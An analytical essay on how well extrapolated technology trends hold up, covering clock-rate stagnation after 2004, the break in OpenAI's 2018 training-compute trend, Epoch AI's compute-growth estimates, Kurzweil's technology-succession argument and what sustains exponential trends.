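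### Clock rates

Clock rates rose for decades, but that trend ended around 2004. Until then, single processors had been getting about 100 times faster every decade.

In 2004, with 30 years of data, the random-walk model would have forecast another 100-fold gain by 2014. Even with a σ of 0.38 and the correction for runs of good and bad years, the 95 percent range would have been 2.6-fold to 3,900-fold. Growth then slowed to about twofold per decade, which is below that range.

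Farmer and Lafond included some broken trends in their data and found that the breaks were too small and rare to ruin the forecasts on average. But their model doesn't account for physical limits, such as the heat that stopped clock rates from rising. To predict that limit, a forecaster needed to know about voltage and leaking current, which records of past clock rates don't include.

### OpenAI's trend of 2018

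*AI and Compute*, published by OpenAI in 2018, measured the training compute of well-known AI systems. Training compute rose 300,000-fold from AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned Go by playing against itself. It doubled every 3.4 months, or grew about 11.5-fold a year. Better chips contributed, but compute grew mainly because researchers kept finding ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them.

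OpenAI said that past trends could not show how long this one would last, but that it might continue for "several more years". Start-ups were developing new AI chips, and companies could move chips from running models to training them. The largest training runs used hardware that cost only a few million dollars, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware, so OpenAI concluded that "absolute limits remain far away".

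If prices don't change, a $5 million hardware bill that grows 11.5-fold a year reaches $1 trillion in five years. Cheaper chips would have delayed that only slightly.

OpenAI's trend ended almost immediately. GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, needed only about 1.5 times as much computing power as AlphaGo Zero, according to an analysis by Lyzhov cited in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022). If the trend had continued, it would have needed over 500 times as much.

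By the middle of 2025, the gap was enormous. OpenAI's figures put AlphaGo Zero at about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Extending the trend by 93 months, to July 2025, gives

1.5 × 10^23 × 2^(93/3.4) ≈ 2.6 × 10^31 FLOP

Epoch AI's largest published estimate is about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for Grok 4, released that month, so the forecast is about 50,000 times too high. Epoch AI also estimates that Grok 4 cost $490 million to train. At the same price per operation, a model that followed OpenAI's trend would have cost about $25 trillion.

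Training compute still grew quickly over those years. From AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4, it rose about 3,300-fold, doubling roughly every eight months.

Part of the problem was the choice of end point. Epoch AI leaves AlphaGo Zero out of its preferred trend because most of the model's computing went into simulating games to produce training data. Including it makes earlier growth look faster and later growth slower. Epoch AI also suggests, without much confidence, that AI experiments before 2018 were small compared with the computers available, so developers could quickly increase the computing they used by running on existing machines. Beyond about 10^22 FLOP, they needed large purpose-built clusters, and growth slowed.

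Language models had a similar slowdown. Training compute for notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year from 2017 to 2024. But growth for the ten largest slowed to about fivefold a year around the middle of 2020, when their compute caught up with that of the largest AI models of any kind.

### Three eras of training compute

Sevilla and colleagues collected figures for 123 milestone AI systems and divided the history since 1952 into three eras. The table adds OpenAI's trend and the current one from Epoch AI:

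| Models | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All milestone models | 1952–2010 | 21.3 months | 1.5-fold |
| Milestone models of ordinary size | 2010–2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |
| Unusually large models | 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3-fold |
| OpenAI's selection | 2012–2017 | 3.4 months | 11.5-fold |
| Largest language models | since 2020 | 5.2 months | 5-fold |

The first era lasted almost 60 years and ended when growth in training compute accelerated. Until then, compute had grown at about the pace of Moore's law. OpenAI later added to its analysis that booms and busts in AI funding seem to have had little effect on this growth. For most of the era, researchers apparently got more computing power from better computers, without needing much larger budgets.

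In late 2015, companies began training models that used 10 to 100 times as much computing power as other models at the time. Sevilla and colleagues treat these large models as a separate trend, which explains why earlier studies disagreed. OpenAI's trend line ran from ordinary models in 2012 to a very large one in 2017, so it was steeper than the trend for either group. Lyzhov's ran from one very large model to another and looked almost flat.

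But Sevilla and colleagues first picked out the large models by judgement and then found a statistical rule that matched their choice, and they say they are not confident in the distinction. Their trend for large models, based on just 16 systems, was also a poor forecast, this time because it was too low. It stood at about 8 × 10^23 FLOP in early 2022, and doubling every 9.9 months would have taken it to about 1.4 × 10^25 by July 2025. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-4 had passed that level in March 2023, and Grok 4 used about 35 times that amount.

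In May 2024, Epoch AI switched to a simpler definition, the ten largest models at any time, and recommended a growth rate of four- to fivefold a year. This forecast has been more accurate. The largest model whose training compute Epoch could estimate then was Google's Gemini Ultra, from December 2023, at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Growing four- to fivefold a year, that figure would reach between 4.5 × 10^26 and 6.4 × 10^26 by July 2025, and Grok 4 fell inside that range. However, this test covers only one model and the first 14 months after the forecast.

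It is also getting harder to tell whether the trend is continuing, because few companies publish their training compute. Epoch AI labels many of its estimates "low-precision" or "speculative". Its estimate for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranges from 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, a ninefold difference equal to more than a year of growth.

*Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), a question on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's site, asks whether anyone will train a model with at least 10^27 FLOP before June 2027. The result will be a weak test of whether the trend is continuing, because that threshold is only twice the compute used to train Grok 4. At fivefold growth a year, the largest run would use around 10^28 FLOP by then, so the answer could be "yes" even if growth had slowed sharply.

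### New technologies replacing old ones

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who writes about the future of technology, argues that computing as a whole doesn't slow down when a single technology does, because a new one takes over each time. His series runs from electromechanical calculators through relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors to integrated circuits. He compares them by how many calculations per second a fixed amount of money buys. If he is right, the limits of today's chips matter much less than they seem to.

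History gives his claim some support. Farmer and Lafond cite two long-term studies of computers that found growth faster than exponential. They suggest that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only for periods of 50 years or less. Hard drives improved about as fast as transistors for decades, although their performance depends on different physics. When clock rates stalled, researchers who trained neural networks moved to GPUs.

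That last case also shows the claim's weakness, because the replacement worked only for some tasks. Nothing has replaced rising clock rates for programs whose steps must run in order, so whether computing "kept improving" after 2004 depends on the program.

In hindsight, anyone can choose a measure that kept improving. Moore complained in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (Moore, 1995) that people had come to use his name for almost anything in the semiconductor industry that makes a straight line on a logarithmic graph. *Moore's law, Wright's law and the Countdown to Exponential Space* (Berleant, Kodali and colleagues, 2021) cites a chart by Steve Jurvetson titled "120 years of Moore's law", a period about twice as long as integrated circuits have existed. SemiAnalysis lists several proposed replacements for Moore's law, including performance per watt and Huang's law. With enough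 candidates, one of them will probably show steady exponential growth whatever happens to chips.

The choice of technologies raises the same problem, since Kurzweil's series includes only those that succeeded. A fair test would list the promising candidates of, say, 1980 and count how many took over. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* looked at the breakthrough technologies that MIT's *Technology Review* picked in advance and judged the forecasts poor. This suggests that people are bad at naming a replacement beforehand, but it doesn't show that none will come.

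Bloom and colleagues found that research effort across the whole US economy had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth had not increased. They were testing a related idea, that new technologies make up for research getting harder within each existing one. If that were true, the same number of researchers should keep producing the same economic growth. New technologies did appear, from the transistor to gene editing, but finding them took more and more research.

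Kurzweil's argument therefore gives some reason to expect computing to keep improving in some form over several decades, but little reason to expect that a replacement will be ready when GPUs slow down or that it will suit neural networks. Quantum computers, for example, are still far behind GPUs at training neural networks.

### What keeps a trend going

The clearest difference between the long-lived trends and the short ones is how fast the effort behind them has to grow. Research effort on transistors grew about 7 percent a year, and an industry with growing sales can pay for that for a long time. OpenAI's trend required budgets to grow several-fold every year, which no industry can sustain for more than a few years.

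Trends also tend to last longer when there is more than one way to continue them. Chip makers who reached the limit of one printing method could switch to another, but higher clock rates depended on lower voltages, and chip makers had no substitute when voltages stopped falling. Trends that start from a very low level call for particular caution, since they may be fast only because developers are catching up with what existing machines and budgets already allow.

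By these standards, chip speed should be the most durable of the trends behind AI. It has a long record, depends on research budgets that grow fairly slowly, and has several possible sources of further improvement, such as stacked memory and faster links between chips. But a good part of past growth came from shorter number formats and Tensor Cores, so growth over the next ten years is more likely to fall below the old trend than above it.

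Price-performance is harder to judge because Epoch AI's growth rate of 49 percent a year comes from only three years of sales. If m is 3 instead of 18, the τ²/m term for a ten-year forecast rises from 5.6 to 33. With a σ of 0.24 and no correction, the most likely gain is 54-fold, but the 95 percent range runs from about 2-fold to 1,200-fold. Older GPU records show growth of 32 to 41 percent a year over 15 years or more, so that range is safer for long forecasts.

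Growth in spending is the trend most likely to end first. If the cost of the largest training run kept growing 3.5-fold a year, it would rise from Grok 4's $490 million to $1 trillion in about six years, by 2031. At the 7 percent annual growth that sustained Moore's law, the same rise would take more than a century.

A slowdown in spending could also slow the improvement of chips. If Wright's law is the true one, costs fall because manufacturers gain experience, and experience builds up more slowly when orders do. Performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year while the computing power sold has grown about 2.5-fold, which gives

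w = ln 1.49 / ln 2.5 ≈ 0.44

On that figure, the cost of computing falls by about 26 percent each time the total amount ever sold doubles. If that total grew only 1.5-fold a year, performance per dollar would grow about 19 percent a year instead of 49. The estimate uses three years of prices, which include Nvidia's profits, and chips might have become cheaper even if production hadn't grown. The hindcasts can't test this, because production almost never stopped growing in the technologies Nagy and colleagues studied.
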